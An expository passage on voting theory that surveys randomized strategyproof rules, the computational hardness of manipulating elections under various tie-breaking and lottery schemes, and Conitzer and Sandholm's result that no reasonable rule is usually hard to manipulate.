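Plurality still fails this test. Suppose a voter ranks the options c, a, b and thinks each other voter is equally likely to rank them a, b, c or b, a, c. She knows that c cannot win but that a and b may tie, so she does better by putting a first. With 10,000 other voters, the probability of a tie is about 0.8%.

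A rule called repeated plurality elimination removes this temptation:

1. Count the first places and eliminate every option that trails the leader by more than a set margin, somewhat larger than the square root of the number of voters.
2. Transfer the ballots to the remaining options and count again, until no option falls outside the margin.
3. Elect the plurality winner among the options that are left.

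With 10 million voters, the margin could be about 35,000 votes. If the c,a,b voter thinks that a and b are equally popular, the chance that they end up more than 35,000 votes apart is below 1 in 10²⁶. So she expects both to survive and c to drop out whatever she does, and her ballot then counts for a. If she thinks that one option is ahead, its lead is at least one percentage point, or 100,000 votes, and the trailing option almost certainly drops out. In both cases she expects to have practically no influence on which options survive. She thinks the survivors are equally popular, so under plurality she does best by voting for the one she likes most.

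The expected gain from lying is now exponentially small in the number of voters, so using the punishing rule with a similarly small probability makes honesty strictly optimal for voters who have coarse beliefs and a minimum gap between their utilities. A variant close to instant-runoff voting works the same way. It eliminates all options nearly tied for the fewest first places, instead of only the last one. Under both rules, as under ordinary instant-runoff voting, moving an option up a ballot can make it lose.

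An electorate could plausibly use these rules, and Leung and colleagues suggest that they help to explain why voters may not lie much in practice. But the protection depends heavily on restricting voters' beliefs to a grid of whole percentages. Under repeated plurality elimination, a voter can decide whether an option survives when it trails by almost exactly 35,000 votes, or 0.35 percentage points. Someone who believes that b trails by about that much has a reason to lie. The grid excludes her, but real voters can read polls with decimals. If she considers every lead between zero and one point possible, the chance that her ballot settles b's survival is of order 1/n, the same order as the chance of breaking a tie under plurality. The rule has moved the point at which a single vote matters from a tie to the 0.35-point margin.

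### Giving dominated options a small chance

The random dictatorship theorem depends on ex post efficiency. A 1% chance of electing a dominated option, one that every voter ranks below the same other option, might be acceptable in exchange for a better rule. Brandt and colleagues worked out exactly how much a rule can improve by allowing such a chance while remaining fully strategyproof.

If a strategyproof rule for m options never gives a dominated option a probability above β, it must use a random dictatorship with probability at least 1 − mβ. With ten options and a limit of 1%, that probability is at least 90%. A strategyproof rule with no random dictatorship component must therefore sometimes give a dominated option a probability of at least 1/m, which is no better than ignoring the ballots and drawing an option uniformly at random. With at least four options, the only rules that treat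 voters alike and use a random dictatorship with probability exactly 1 − mβ are mixtures of random ballot and a uniform draw.

Raising a Condorcet winner's guaranteed chance towards the maximum of 2/m also means accepting more inefficiency. With at least four options and five voters, a rule that guarantees a Condorcet winner a probability of α must sometimes give a dominated option a probability of at least α(m − 2)/(m − 1). The only rules that reach this bound while treating all voters alike and all options alike are mixtures of random ballot and random pair. The table gives the figures for ten options and a large electorate.

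| Rule | Least chance of a Condorcet winner | Greatest chance of a dominated option | Share of random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Uniform draw | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Borda-proportional | just over 10% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Random pair | 20% | 17.8% | 0 |
| Half random ballot, half random pair | 10% | 8.9% | 50% |

Point-voting and supporting-size rules can't help a compromise option without helping a dominated one almost as much. Two profiles show why. In the first, every voter ranks x first and y second, so y is dominated. In the second, nobody ranks y first, but y is a Condorcet winner that narrowly beats every rival. A point-voting rule gives this compromise a chance of winning only if second places earn probability, and every voter ranks the dominated y second. A supporting-size rule rewards an option for each rival it beats, and the dominated y beats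 every rival except x unanimously.

A group gains very little by accepting slight inefficiency. It can replace part of random ballot with random pair, but with ten options even the best mixture gives a Condorcet winner only a one-in-five chance of winning.

### Trusting voters to have certain utilities

The other option is to still require a good outcome but remove the incentive to lie for only some voters. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, requires that no voter gain by lying if her utilities belong to a set the designer specifies, such as the utilities of voters who like their favourite far more than anything else.

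He first modifies random ballot. An option wins for certain if all but at most k voters rank it first, and otherwise the organisers draw a ballot as usual. A voter has a reason to lie when her second choice is one first place short of certain victory. With n voters, ranking it first instead means giving up a 1/n chance of her favourite to avoid a k/n risk of something worse. The rule is therefore strategyproof exactly for voters who prefer their first choice to their second by at least k times as much as they prefer their second to their last.

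If a voter's favourite is worth 1 and their last choice 0, then for k = 1 the second choice can be worth at most 1/2, or the voter may gain by misreporting. With 100 voters, however, this version only raises an option's chance of winning from 99% to 100% when 99 of them rank it first. For k = 10, an option with 90 first places is certain to win, but the second choice can be worth at most 1/11. The rule is most useful for electorates where almost nobody accepts a compromise.

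Another of Lederer's rules elects any option that more than half of the voters rank first. Otherwise, it picks uniformly at random among the options with at least one first place. It is strategyproof for voters who value their second choice no more than the average of all the options. In the seven-voter election, each option wins with probability 1/3. If the seventh voter, who ranks c,b,a, puts b first, b has four of the seven first places and wins for certain, so she gains if she values b more than the average of a and c. This rule is more decisive when there is a majority, but without one, an option with a single first place is as likely to win as the front-runners.

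Lederer proves that no rule that uses only how often each option appears in each position can do much better than these two. Always electing the Condorcet winner when one exists is even harder to combine with strategyproofness. With four or more options, no rule that does this is strategyproof, even if the designer knows exactly what each position on a ballot is worth to every voter, except possibly when there are very few voters.

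His proof uses two elections. In the first, which has a majority cycle, three voters could each make their second choice the Condorcet winner by lying. Honest voting leads to a lottery that on average gives them their first, second and last choices equally often. For lying not to help them, this lottery must be worth at least as much as the second choice. In the second election, voters who rank the Condorcet winner second to last could lie to create a cycle, so a similar lottery must be worth no more than the second-to-last choice. Both conditions can hold only if the second choice is worth no more than the second-to-last, which is false when there are at least four options.

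With three options, electing the Condorcet winner, or drawing uniformly if there is none, is strategyproof if every voter values her second choice exactly halfway between the other two. Apart from profiles with majority ties, it is the only rule that works. But a voter who values her second choice at 0.51 instead of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can gain by lying, so no real electorate meets this condition.

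Voters who are nearly indifferent between their two favourites most limit what a strategyproof rule can achieve. Suppose the gap between a voter's first and second choices is one hundredth of the gap between the second and third. Then no ex post efficient rule that is strategyproof for such voters can guarantee a 62% chance to every option with 60% of the first places. Random ballot gives such an option a 60% chance. As the gap between the top two choices closes, random ballot becomes the most decisive of these rules. Supporters of a small party who also like a larger one are in this position, and they are the voters most likely to consider lying.

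Other recent work changes how voters compare lotteries. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025) studies voters who judge a lottery by a single result, such as the median. For some choices of that result, a rule can be both efficient and strategyproof, but nobody has yet described all such rules for three or more options. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) considers rules that may return several winners at once, where a voter values a set of winners at the average of their utilities. With at least four options, the strategyproof rules that always choose a unanimous favourite pick one or two voters at random and return their first choices. With three options and at least four voters, a larger family of rules qualifies.

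## Does randomization make a profitable lie hard to compute?

Strategyproof rules give up a great deal to ensure that no voter can gain by lying. Another approach is to keep a familiar rule, accept that some lies would benefit the voter, and try to make those lies too hard to find. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) introduced this approach and compared the problem to cryptography, where reading a message should be easy for its recipient and hard for everybody else.

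In the easiest case for a manipulator, she knows all the other ballots and only has to work out whether some ballot of hers would make a particular option, p, win. For most standard rules she can do this quickly. She puts p first and then fills the places below it one at a time, each with any option that can go there without stopping p from winning. If she reaches a place that no remaining option can fill, then no ballot of hers can make p win.

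In the Borda election from the first section, two voters rank b,a,c,d and the third wants a to win. She puts a first, which gives it 7 points. Putting b second would give it 8 points, so she puts c there. Putting b third would tie it with a, so she puts d there. That leaves b last with 6 points, and a wins. With m options, this method takes at most about m² such checks. It works for plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland.

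Filling the ballot one place at a time fails under a tie-breaking rule that chess federations use. Among options with equal Copeland scores, the rule picks the one whose beaten opponents have the highest total score. Moving an option up the ballot may therefore also help the rivals that beat it. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulation under this rule is NP-complete, although finding the winner is still easy.

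### What "hard" means

Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which, when the answer is yes, there is a solution that can be checked efficiently. The standard example is whether the variables in a logical formula can each be made true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y" or "not x or y", holds. Checking one assignment is quick, but 100 variables allow more than 10³⁰ assignments.

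A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would yield efficient methods for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe none exists.

Problems in the class #P (pronounced "sharp P") involve counting solutions, such as the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any of these. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Many problems of planning under uncertainty are in PSPACE, because each decision has to account for everything that may happen later. Researchers believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder still.

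Researchers prove that manipulation is hard by using a reduction. They show how to turn any instance of a known hard problem into an election, so that an efficient method for finding a profitable lie would also solve the known problem efficiently.

### A preliminary round

Conitzer and Sandholm wanted to make ordinary voting rules hard to manipulate by adding a round before them. In this round, the organisers pair up the options and eliminate the loser of each two-way contest. If the number of options is odd, one goes through without a contest. The ordinary rule then chooses among the survivors, using the same ballots.

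In the seven-voter election, plurality with this extra round elects b, the Condorcet winner, whichever pair meets first. The seventh voter, who gained by lying under plurality, can no longer do so. With more options, profitable lies remain, and how hard they are to find depends on when the organisers choose the pairings.

If they announce the pairings before the vote, manipulation is NP-hard for plurality, Borda, maximin and single transferable vote. The reduction starts from a logical formula. Take the three clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "x or not y". The election has these options:

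- p, the option that the manipulator wants to win
- four options that stand for x, not x, y and not y
- one option for each clause
- four fillers that everybody ranks last

The organisers pair x with not x and y with not y. They pair p and each clause option with a filler, which loses. The other 62 voters split evenly between x and not x, and between y and not y, so the manipulator's ballot decides both contests. Her choice of winners makes each variable true or false.

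In the plurality vote that follows, 14 of the 62 voters rank p first, and each of the three clause options has 12 voters who rank it first. The other twelve voters form three groups of four, one per clause. Each group ranks first the options that make its clause true, then the clause option. If any option that makes the clause true survives, the group votes for one of these, and the clause option stays at 12. If none survives, the group votes for the clause option, which then has 16 votes and beats p. So p wins exactly when the manipulator's choices satisfy all three clauses. Of her four choices here, only saving both x and y works. A formula with 100 variables would give her more than 10³⁰ choices.

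This version of the rule uses no randomness. Elkind and Lipmaa's *Hybrid Voting Protocols and Hardness of Manipulation* shows more generally that combining two rules can make manipulation NP-hard even when each rule alone is easy to manipulate.

The hard elections are also unusual because the manipulator must hold the deciding vote in many contests at once. If 100 other voters chose sides at random, a given contest would tie about 8% of the time, and ten independent contests would all tie about once in 100 billion elections.

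### Drawing the pairings after the vote

If the organisers draw the pairings at random after collecting the ballots, the manipulator must decide whether she can give p at least a certain probability of winning. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is #P-hard.

Their reduction uses the problem of counting matchings. Suppose three workers must fill three jobs, and each worker can do only some of them. Finding one way to fill all the jobs is easy, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting all the ways is #P-hard for large numbers of workers and jobs.

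In the election, each job becomes a "blocker", an option that keeps p from winning if it survives the preliminary round. Each worker becomes a "helper", which beats exactly the blockers for the jobs that the worker can do. With three jobs and three workers, there are seven options including p, so the round has three contests and a bye. For p to win, the round must eliminate all three blockers, which happens only if p gets the bye and each blocker meets a helper that beats it.

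Suppose the blockers are x, y and z, and the helpers are a, b and c. Helper a beats x and y, b beats y and z, and c beats x and z. Two matchings eliminate all the blockers: a–x, b–y, c–z and a–y, b–z, c–x. With p, there are seven options and 105 possible draws, so p wins with probability 2/105. Anyone who can compute this probability can multiply it by 105 to get the number of matchings.

The other voters decide every contest between a helper and a blocker, and between p and a blocker, by at least two votes, and the main vote isn't close either. Two helpers tie if they meet, as do two blockers, but after either pairing at least one blocker survives and p loses. The manipulator therefore can't change p's chance of winning. The only hard part is calculating that chance, which is the same for every ballot she could cast. Since no lie can help her in these elections, the proof doesn't show that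 a useful lie is hard to find.

### Estimating the chance by simulation

A manipulator can also avoid the calculation. She knows the ballots and the way the organisers draw, so she can simulate the draw on a computer many times and count how often p wins. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the share of wins in N simulated draws differs from the true probability by more than t with probability at most

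2e^(−2Nt²).

To be within 0.01 of the truth with 95% confidence, she needs 2e^(−0.0002N) to be at most 0.05, which gives N = ln 40/0.0002, or about 18,500 draws. This number doesn't depend on how many voters or options there are. Each simulated draw takes a shuffle and one count of the ballots, so a laptop can do them all quickly.

She also has to compare ballots. With seven options there are 5,040 of them, and about 61,000 draws, reused for every ballot, are enough to estimate p's chance under all of them to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. With many more options she can't try every ballot, and would have to start from a plausible one and improve it step by step, with no guarantee of finding the best.

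Simulation can't tell apart two very small probabilities, but a voter rarely needs to. In the matching election with k blockers and k helpers, p's chance is highest when every helper beats every blocker, and it then equals k! divided by 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2k + 1). This maximum is about 0.5% with 13 options and 0.03% with 21. The hard problem in these large elections is therefore computing exactly how close p's chance is to zero.

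A separate weakness is that whoever draws the pairings can influence the result. *Small Coalitions Cannot Manipulate Voting* removes this weakness with one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and extends the hardness results to elections in which a large fraction of the voters manipulate.

### Alternating between drawing and voting

In Conitzer and Sandholm's last version, the organisers reveal the pairings bit by bit and ask voters for parts of their rankings in between. The manipulator then has to answer some questions before she knows which candidates will face each other, which makes her problem PSPACE-hard.

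The reduction again uses a logical formula, but the manipulator controls only half of the variables. For each of the others, a random draw pairs one of the two options, "y" or "not y", with a weak opponent, which it beats, and the other with a strong opponent, which eliminates it. After each draw, the organisers ask all voters to compare "x" with "not x" for one of the manipulator's variables. The other voters are tied, so her answer decides. She doesn't know the later draws when she answers, so she needs a plan that gives the formula the best chance of being true. With 30 random draws, the plan has to cover about a billion possible sequences.

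Simulation is less useful here because the value of each answer depends on how she will answer later questions, so this is a better case for computational protection than the matching election. The procedure also requires much more of voters, who have to take part in several rounds. Conitzer and Sandholm call it "detailed and quite complicated", but they point out that the hardness also applies to any broader family of procedures that includes it.

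### Elections with few options

All three reductions need the number of options to grow. With five options, a single manipulator has 120 possible ballots and can try them all. *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, shows that manipulation can remain hard with a handful of options when a coalition's members have votes of different weights, as shareholders do.

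Their example of what chance can do is a knockout tournament, in which options meet in two-way contests until one is left. If the coalition knows the schedule, its problem is easy for any number of options. Starting from the first round, it works out which options could win each part of the tournament. An option can win a part if it can win its own half of that part and beat some possible winner of the other half. The order within one half doesn't affect contests in the other, so the coalition can arrange both by ranking every option in the option's half above every option in the other half.

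If the organisers draw the schedule after the vote, the problem is still easy with up to six options but NP-complete with seven. Conitzer and colleagues prove that, with six or fewer options, whatever a coalition can achieve with different ballots it can also achieve if all its members vote alike, so it has to try at most 720 ballots.

With seven options, members may need to vote differently. Suppose p beats a, b and c but loses to d, e and f. Of a, b and c, only a beats d, only b beats e, and only c beats f. Option d beats e, e beats f, and f beats d. Suppose the draw gives p a bye and pairs a with b, d with e, and c with f. Then d beats e, and c beats f but loses to p in the semifinal.

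- If a beats b, then a goes on to beat d, and p beats a in the final.
- If b beats a, then d beats b, and p loses to d in the final.

So the coalition wants a to beat b. By symmetry it also wants b to beat c and c to beat a, and no single ballot can support all three results.

With six options this conflict doesn't arise. If p beats three options, only two can beat p. In the critical case, each of the three options that lose to p beats just one of the two that beat p, so two of the losing options beat the same one. The order between these two losing options makes no difference to p.

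The problem is hard because the coalition has to divide its weight. Suppose it has 100 votes and needs a to beat b, b to beat c, and c to beat a. Among the other voters, b leads a by 99 votes, b leads c by one, and c leads a by one. Every member must therefore rank a above b. At least 50 votes must rank b above c, and at least 50 must rank c above a, but a ballot with a above b can't do both. So the coalition must cast exactly 50 votes for the order a,b,c and 50 for c,a,b. Members with 30, 26, 24 and 20 votes can do that, but members with 40, 34 and 26 can't. Deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two equal halves is NP-complete.

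This result gives little practical protection. Computers can easily split a list of moderate numbers evenly. For 30 shareholders with up to 1,000 votes each, a computer only has to track which of the 15,000 possible subtotals they can reach. The coalition also gains almost nothing from the split. Of the 315 possible draws, p wins in nine if the coalition splits perfectly and in eight if all members vote a,b,c.

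Other rules are hard for weighted coalitions with fewer options and no random draw:

| Rule | Fewest options for which a weighted coalition's problem is NP-hard |
|---|---|
| Plurality | never hard |
| Knockout with a known schedule | never hard |
| Borda, veto, single transferable vote | 3 |
| Copeland, maximin | 4 |
| Knockout with a schedule drawn after the vote | 7 |

These results all concern making a chosen option win. If the coalition only wants to stop a particular option from winning, a successful manipulation is easy to compute under Borda, veto, Copeland and maximin. Its members rank that option last and try each of the others in first place.

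### Drawing the voters

The organisers can also draw the voters, rather than the pairings, by lot. *Lot-based Voting Rules* (Walsh and Xia, 2012) studies rules that pick k ballots at random and apply an ordinary voting rule to those alone. With k = 1 this is random ballot.

Venice used one such procedure, a complicated series of lotteries, to elect its Doge for over 500 years. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, draws ten people from about 100 volunteers every two years, and these ten nominate its chair. The task force has published a method that lets anyone check that the draw was random.

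A manipulator who wants to know p's chance of winning has to account for every group of ballots that the organisers might draw. There are about 17 trillion ways to draw ten ballots from 100. Under plurality she can still compute the chance efficiently, but under Borda, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs (a rule that settles the contests with the largest majorities first), it is NP-hard even to decide whether p has any chance.

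The proof for Borda uses the exact cover problem. Suppose p has nine rivals, each voter ranks six of them just above p and the other three far below it, and the organisers draw three ballots. Then p wins only if each rival is far below p on exactly one of the three ballots. Deciding whether the electorate contains three such ballots becomes hard as the number of rivals and the number of ballots drawn grow.

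Walsh and Xia prove that manipulation is NP-hard as well, but under Borda the manipulator's best ballot is obvious. She puts p first and its rivals last, and p then wins whenever the organisers draw her ballot. She can't easily compute p's chance when they don't draw it, but she can't influence that chance anyway. Walsh and Xia also prove that it is hard to decide whether a different ballot would improve p's chance at all. Putting p first never lowers its chance, so she can do it without knowing the answer.

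For a fixed number of options, Walsh and Xia give an efficient algorithm for computing p's exact chance of winning. It groups voters with the same ranking and works through the possible numbers of each. With five options and n voters, it takes on the order of n¹²⁰ steps, or 10²⁴⁰ for 100 voters, so the calculation can't be run in practice even though the problem is formally easy. Simulation needs the same 18,500 draws whether the exact problem is formally easy or hard.

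### Breaking ties by lot

Many rules use chance only to break ties. Svetlana Obraztsova, Edith Elkind and Noam Hazon showed in 2011 that when each tied option has an equal chance of winning, a single voter can still efficiently compute a manipulation for every positional scoring rule. In *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking*, Obraztsova and Elkind proved that random tie-breaking makes Copeland and maximin NP-hard to manipulate, although both are easy to manipulate when a fixed order breaks ties.

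Random tie-breaking can make a profitable lie hard to compute because the manipulator may want to fill the tie with options she likes. Suppose that under Copeland an option she values at 0 is certain to have the top score, and several options she values at 1 could catch up with it. If r of them do, her expected utility is r/(r + 1). Some of the options she values at 1 are tied with each other in two-way contests, and each catches up only if she ranks it above every option it is tied with, so two that are tied with each other can't both catch up. She therefore needs the largest group in which no two options are tied, and finding it is a well-known NP-hard problem.

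Here, unlike in the matching election, the manipulator must search for a good ballot, and simulation doesn't help. She may lose little by settling for a second-best ballot, since helping three options catch up instead of four lowers her expected utility only from 0.8 to 0.75. But Obraztsova and Elkind report that in other Copeland elections no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. The difficulty also depends on what she wants. An extended version of the paper by Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind gives an efficient method for maximin when she cares only about one option winning.

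Another way to break a tie is to draw a ballot at random and elect whichever of the tied options it ranks highest. Debian, a group of software developers, and Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, use voting procedures with this step. The results can differ from those of choosing among the tied options with equal chances. If half the voters rank a,b,c and the other half c,b,a, all three options tie under Borda. Option b then wins a third of the time with equal chances, but never with a random ballot.

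*Ties Matter* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) proves that manipulating Borda and Bucklin is NP-hard when a randomly drawn ballot breaks ties, but computationally easy when each tied candidate has an equal chance of winning. Manipulating plurality and veto is easy under both methods. The paper also constructs a voting rule that is harder to manipulate with equal chances, so neither method is harder in general.

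They then tested how much this matters, using about 420,000 random Borda elections with 3 to 128 options and up to 129 voters. Ties occurred in only 2% to 4% of cases, depending on how they generated the ballots. When ties occurred, the best lie was the same under both methods about 99% of the time. The manipulator's average chance of success was also nearly identical, at 33.3% and 33.5% when all rankings were equally likely. Although the problem is NP-hard, their brute-force program found the best lie within an hour in all but seven elections.

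Breaking ties at random doesn't reliably limit the damage from lying. Bailey and Tovey (2024), in *Impact of Tie-Breaking on the Manipulability of Elections*, compared random tie-breaking with a fixed order under two voting rules, and neither method was always better.

### Keeping the rule uncertain

Voters may also not know which rule the organisers will use. *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty* (Elkind and Erdélyi, 2012) gives the example of a university department that asks its graduate students to rank job candidates without telling them how the hiring committee will use the rankings. In the paper's model, the manipulator has a list of possible rules and wants a ballot that makes their preferred candidate p win under all of them.

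For one manipulator this adds almost no protection. Filling the ballot place by place still works for any list of rules such as plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin. At each step she picks an option that stays below p under every rule on the list. If the list includes both Borda and single transferable vote, manipulation is NP-hard, but single transferable vote is already NP-hard to manipulate by itself.

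For coalitions, more uncertainty can make the problem easier to solve. Under Borda alone, it is NP-hard to work out whether a coalition can make p win. The question becomes easy if the rule could be any positional scoring rule and p must win under all of them. This is because p only has to win, for every k, under the rule that gives one point to each option in a voter's top k. Elkind and Erdélyi solve this by treating the places on the coalition's ballots as a network with limited capacity. The coalition succeeds less often than under Borda alone, because p must win under many rules at once.

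### Who does the computing

Bartholdi and colleagues anticipated several of these weaknesses. They granted that real elections may be too small for the hardness to matter, that people's preferences may have a structure that makes useful lies easy to find, and that rough methods may work well even though no method works every time. Their theorem, like all the hardness results here, concerns the worst case, so it proves that some elections are hard to manipulate but not how many. They would have preferred a rule that is dependably hard to manipulate, but thought that complexity theory could not yet prove such a result. In 2006, Conitzer and Sandholm gave reasons to think that no reasonable rule has this property.

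The protection also depends on who is voting. Conitzer and Sandholm argued that manipulation is a bigger problem when the voters are software agents acting for people or organisations. An expert can write one program for strategic voting and copy it to any number of agents, including those that represent people who know nothing about voting theory. Programs also have more computing power than people and are more likely to find a lie that works. Conitzer and colleagues add that such agents often vote anonymously, so concern for reputation is less likely to deter a dishonest ballot.

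## Why is no reasonable voting rule usually hard to manipulate?

The hardness results so far don't rule out an efficient method that finds a profitable lie in most elections and fails only in a few contrived ones. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, asked whether a better-designed rule could prevent this. No rule can be hard to manipulate in every election, because a manipulator could keep a small table of solved elections and look hers up. But a rule that was hard to manipulate in 99% of elections would still be very useful. Several researchers had looked for one and failed, and Conitzer and Sandholm proved that no rule with two natural properties is usually hard to manipulate.

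### Two conditions on an election

A manipulation instance consists of a voting rule, the ballots and weights of the honest voters, and the weights of the manipulators, who act as a team and know all the other ballots. An algorithm succeeds on the instance if it lists every option the manipulators can elect and, for each, ballots that elect it. This is harder than the usual task of electing one chosen option, so the theorem covers that task too.

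An instance is manipulable if the manipulators can change which option wins. If they can't, any ballots they cast will produce the same winner, so those instances are trivial.

The first condition is weak monotonicity. Suppose the manipulators have some way to elect an option y. In a weakly monotone instance, no other option x can win if all the manipulators rank y first and x last.

Most standard rules meet this condition in every election because they are monotone, meaning that moving a winning option up a ballot never makes it lose. The exceptions among the common rules are single transferable vote and plurality with runoff, which holds a second round between the two options with the most first places. Even these usually meet the condition.

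A voting rule can be weakly monotone without being monotone. Suppose a rule for four options gives 3, 1, 2 and 0 points for first, second, third and last place. An option loses a point when it moves from third to second, so the rule isn't monotone. But if k manipulators all rank y first and x last and x still wins, x must be at least 3k points ahead of y among the other voters. The manipulators can't gain y more than 3k points on x, so y can't win however they vote, and the rule is weakly monotone.

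The second condition is that the manipulators can elect either of exactly two options.

### Find-Two-Winners

Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm works for any voting rule:

1. Choose any ballots for the manipulators and run the rule. Call the winner x.
2. Go through the other options one by one. For each option y, let every manipulator rank y first and x last, and run the rule again.
3. As soon as an option other than x wins, stop and report both winners with the ballots that elected them. If x wins every time, report x alone.

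In the seven-voter election under plurality, three honest voters rank a,b,c, three rank b,c,a, and the seventh voter is the manipulator. Suppose she starts with her true ballot, c,b,a. Option a wins on the alphabetical tie-break. Next she tries c first and a last, which is the same ballot, so a wins again. Then she tries b first and a last, and b wins by four votes to three. The algorithm returns a and b, and this list is complete because c can't win with one first-place vote. Because she started from her true ballot, she also knows that voting honestly elects a. She prefers b, the only other option she can make win, so she lies.

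Her problem is no harder under the other rules from the first section. Under Borda and veto, b wins however she votes. Under Copeland, maximin and single transferable vote, she can elect a or b but never c, and the algorithm finds both possible winners.

With m options, the algorithm runs the rule at most m times, so it is efficient whenever the rule is easy to run. It succeeds on every instance that meets both conditions. Suppose the manipulators can elect only x and y, and the first run elects x. If the algorithm tests y, it has all the manipulators rank y first and x last. Since some manipulator ballots elect y, weak monotonicity ensures that x doesn't win, so y must. If the algorithm stops before testing y, an option other than x has already won, and it must be y. In both cases the algorithm reports x and y.

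The impossibility result follows directly. For any probability p, no efficiently computable voting rule and distribution over instances can have both of these properties:

- A randomly drawn instance is weakly monotone and has exactly two possible winners with probability at least p.
- Every efficient manipulation algorithm succeeds with probability less than p.

For example, if 95% of manipulable elections meet the two conditions, then Find-Two-Winners solves at least 95% of them. The corollary holds for any number of options and any distribution, while an earlier result by Procaccia and Rosenschein covered only one class of rules, a fixed number of options and a specially chosen distribution. But this more general guarantee depends entirely on how often the two conditions hold.

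### Why the method stops at three possible winners

When manipulators can elect any one of three options, one of those options may win only if the manipulators vote differently from one another. Conitzer and Walsh prove this for veto with weighted votes, where the option with the least weight against it wins. In an example built on their proof, one honest voter with weight 99 ranks a last, and four manipulators with weights 60, 52, 48 and 40 want to elect a. They must put at least 100 against b and at least 100 against c. Their total weight is 200, so they must split it exactly in half, with 60 and 40 against one option and 52 and 48 against the other. Any other split leaves b or c with at most 98 against it, so a loses. The manipulators face the same NP-complete splitting problem as the coalition in the seven-option knockout.

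Find-Two-Winners never splits the manipulators between different votes. If all four start by ranking b last, c wins. If they then all rank c last, b wins, and the algorithm stops without finding that a can also win. An algorithm that succeeded on every weakly monotone instance with up to three possible winners would solve the splitting problem, so no such algorithm can be efficient unless every problem in NP has an efficient solution.

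On any manipulable, weakly monotone instance, the algorithm still correctly finds two options the manipulators can elect, but it may miss a third that they like better.

### The experiments

Conitzer and Sandholm tested how often the conditions hold in random elections. They used a model that the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in 1785, in which there is a correct ranking of the options and each voter sees it imperfectly. The model generates a ballot by ordering each pair of options correctly with probability p, and starts over if the result contains a cycle.

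When p is 1, every voter reports the correct ranking, and when p is 0.5, all rankings are equally likely. With three options and p = 0.6, a voter reports the correct ranking 28% of the time and its reverse 8% of the time. About 47% of voters rank the best option first, 32% the second-best and 21% the worst.

For each setting they drew 1,000 manipulable elections, discarding any in which the manipulators made no difference. Under several rules it is NP-hard to tell whether a third option could win, so they used a simple test for each rule that an election passes only if exactly two options can win. The number of elections that passed is therefore a lower bound on the number with exactly two possible winners. The tests use only the manipulators' total weight, so the results for five manipulators with one vote each also apply to, say, two shareholders with three votes and two.

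They studied plurality, Borda, veto, Copeland, maximin, Bucklin, single transferable vote and plurality with runoff, with up to several hundred honest voters.

| Accuracy p | Manipulators | Options | Share of manipulable elections that meet both conditions as the electorate grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 3 | approaches 100% for every rule |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | approaches 100%, or at least exceeds 70%, for every rule |
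| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | similar to the first row, but lower in small electorates |
| 0.6 | 1 | 5 | approaches 100% for every rule except single transferable vote |

They also calculated a bound for any rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. With three options, the bound approaches 100% for p = 0.6 but not for p = 0.5, probably because random ballots produce majority cycles more often, and the Condorcet criterion doesn't say who should win in a cycle.

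The shares are lower for five manipulators in small electorates because a large enough coalition can elect anyone. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) gives an example of a Borda election in which 104 voters rank l,b,u, 98 rank b,l,u, and 7 rank u,b,l. If everyone votes honestly, b wins with 307 points to l's 306 and u's 14. Two of l's supporters can elect l by ranking b last, but they can't elect u. All 104 of l's supporters together can elect u by ranking u,l,b.

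The low figure for single transferable vote with five options is weak evidence about the rule, because the test can fail elections that have only two possible winners. It counts an election as having more than two whenever the manipulators can change who drops out in at least two rounds. Suppose a and b are almost tied in the final round, and d and e are almost tied for last place in the first. One voter can then decide both which of d and e drops out first and which of a and b wins. If the survivor of d and e drops out in the next round anyway, only a and b can win, but the election still fails the test. With more options, there are more rounds in which this can happen. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) reports later experiments on the rule in which a single voter's manipulation was almost always easy to compute or rule out.

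### Should a good rule meet the conditions?

Conitzer and Sandholm also argue that we should want a rule to meet both conditions. They can argue for each one separately. For example, if 95% of manipulable elections are weakly monotone and 90% have exactly two possible winners, at most 15% fail at least one condition, so at least 85% meet both.

Weak monotonicity is the easier condition to defend. If ranking an option higher didn't generally help it, a ballot would no longer express support for anything. Without this condition, it is also trivial to design a rule that is always hard to manipulate but that nobody would want to use, such as one that counts a ballot only if it encodes the solution to a difficult factoring problem.

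The argument for two possible winners is that scores spread out as the electorate grows. Suppose 300 voters each choose one of three options at random. Two options tie for the lead about 4% of the time, and all three tie about 0.3% of the time. With 30,000 voters, the figures are about 0.4% and 0.003%. Close three-way races become rarer much faster than close two-way races, so an election that a few voters can swing is increasingly likely to be between two options. If some options are better than others, the scores separate faster still. Conitzer and Sandholm add that a good rule should separate them. On Condorcet's view, the purpose of an election is to filter out errors in individual judgments and find the best option, and a rule that leaves three options level in a large electorate does this badly.

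They also argue that a critic of an impossibility theorem should ideally produce a sensible rule that violates only the disputed condition. Critics of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1951 result about combining rankings, can do this because common rules violate only its condition that the group's choice between two options not depend on the other options. Critics of the two-winner condition cannot point to such a rule among the eight in the experiments.

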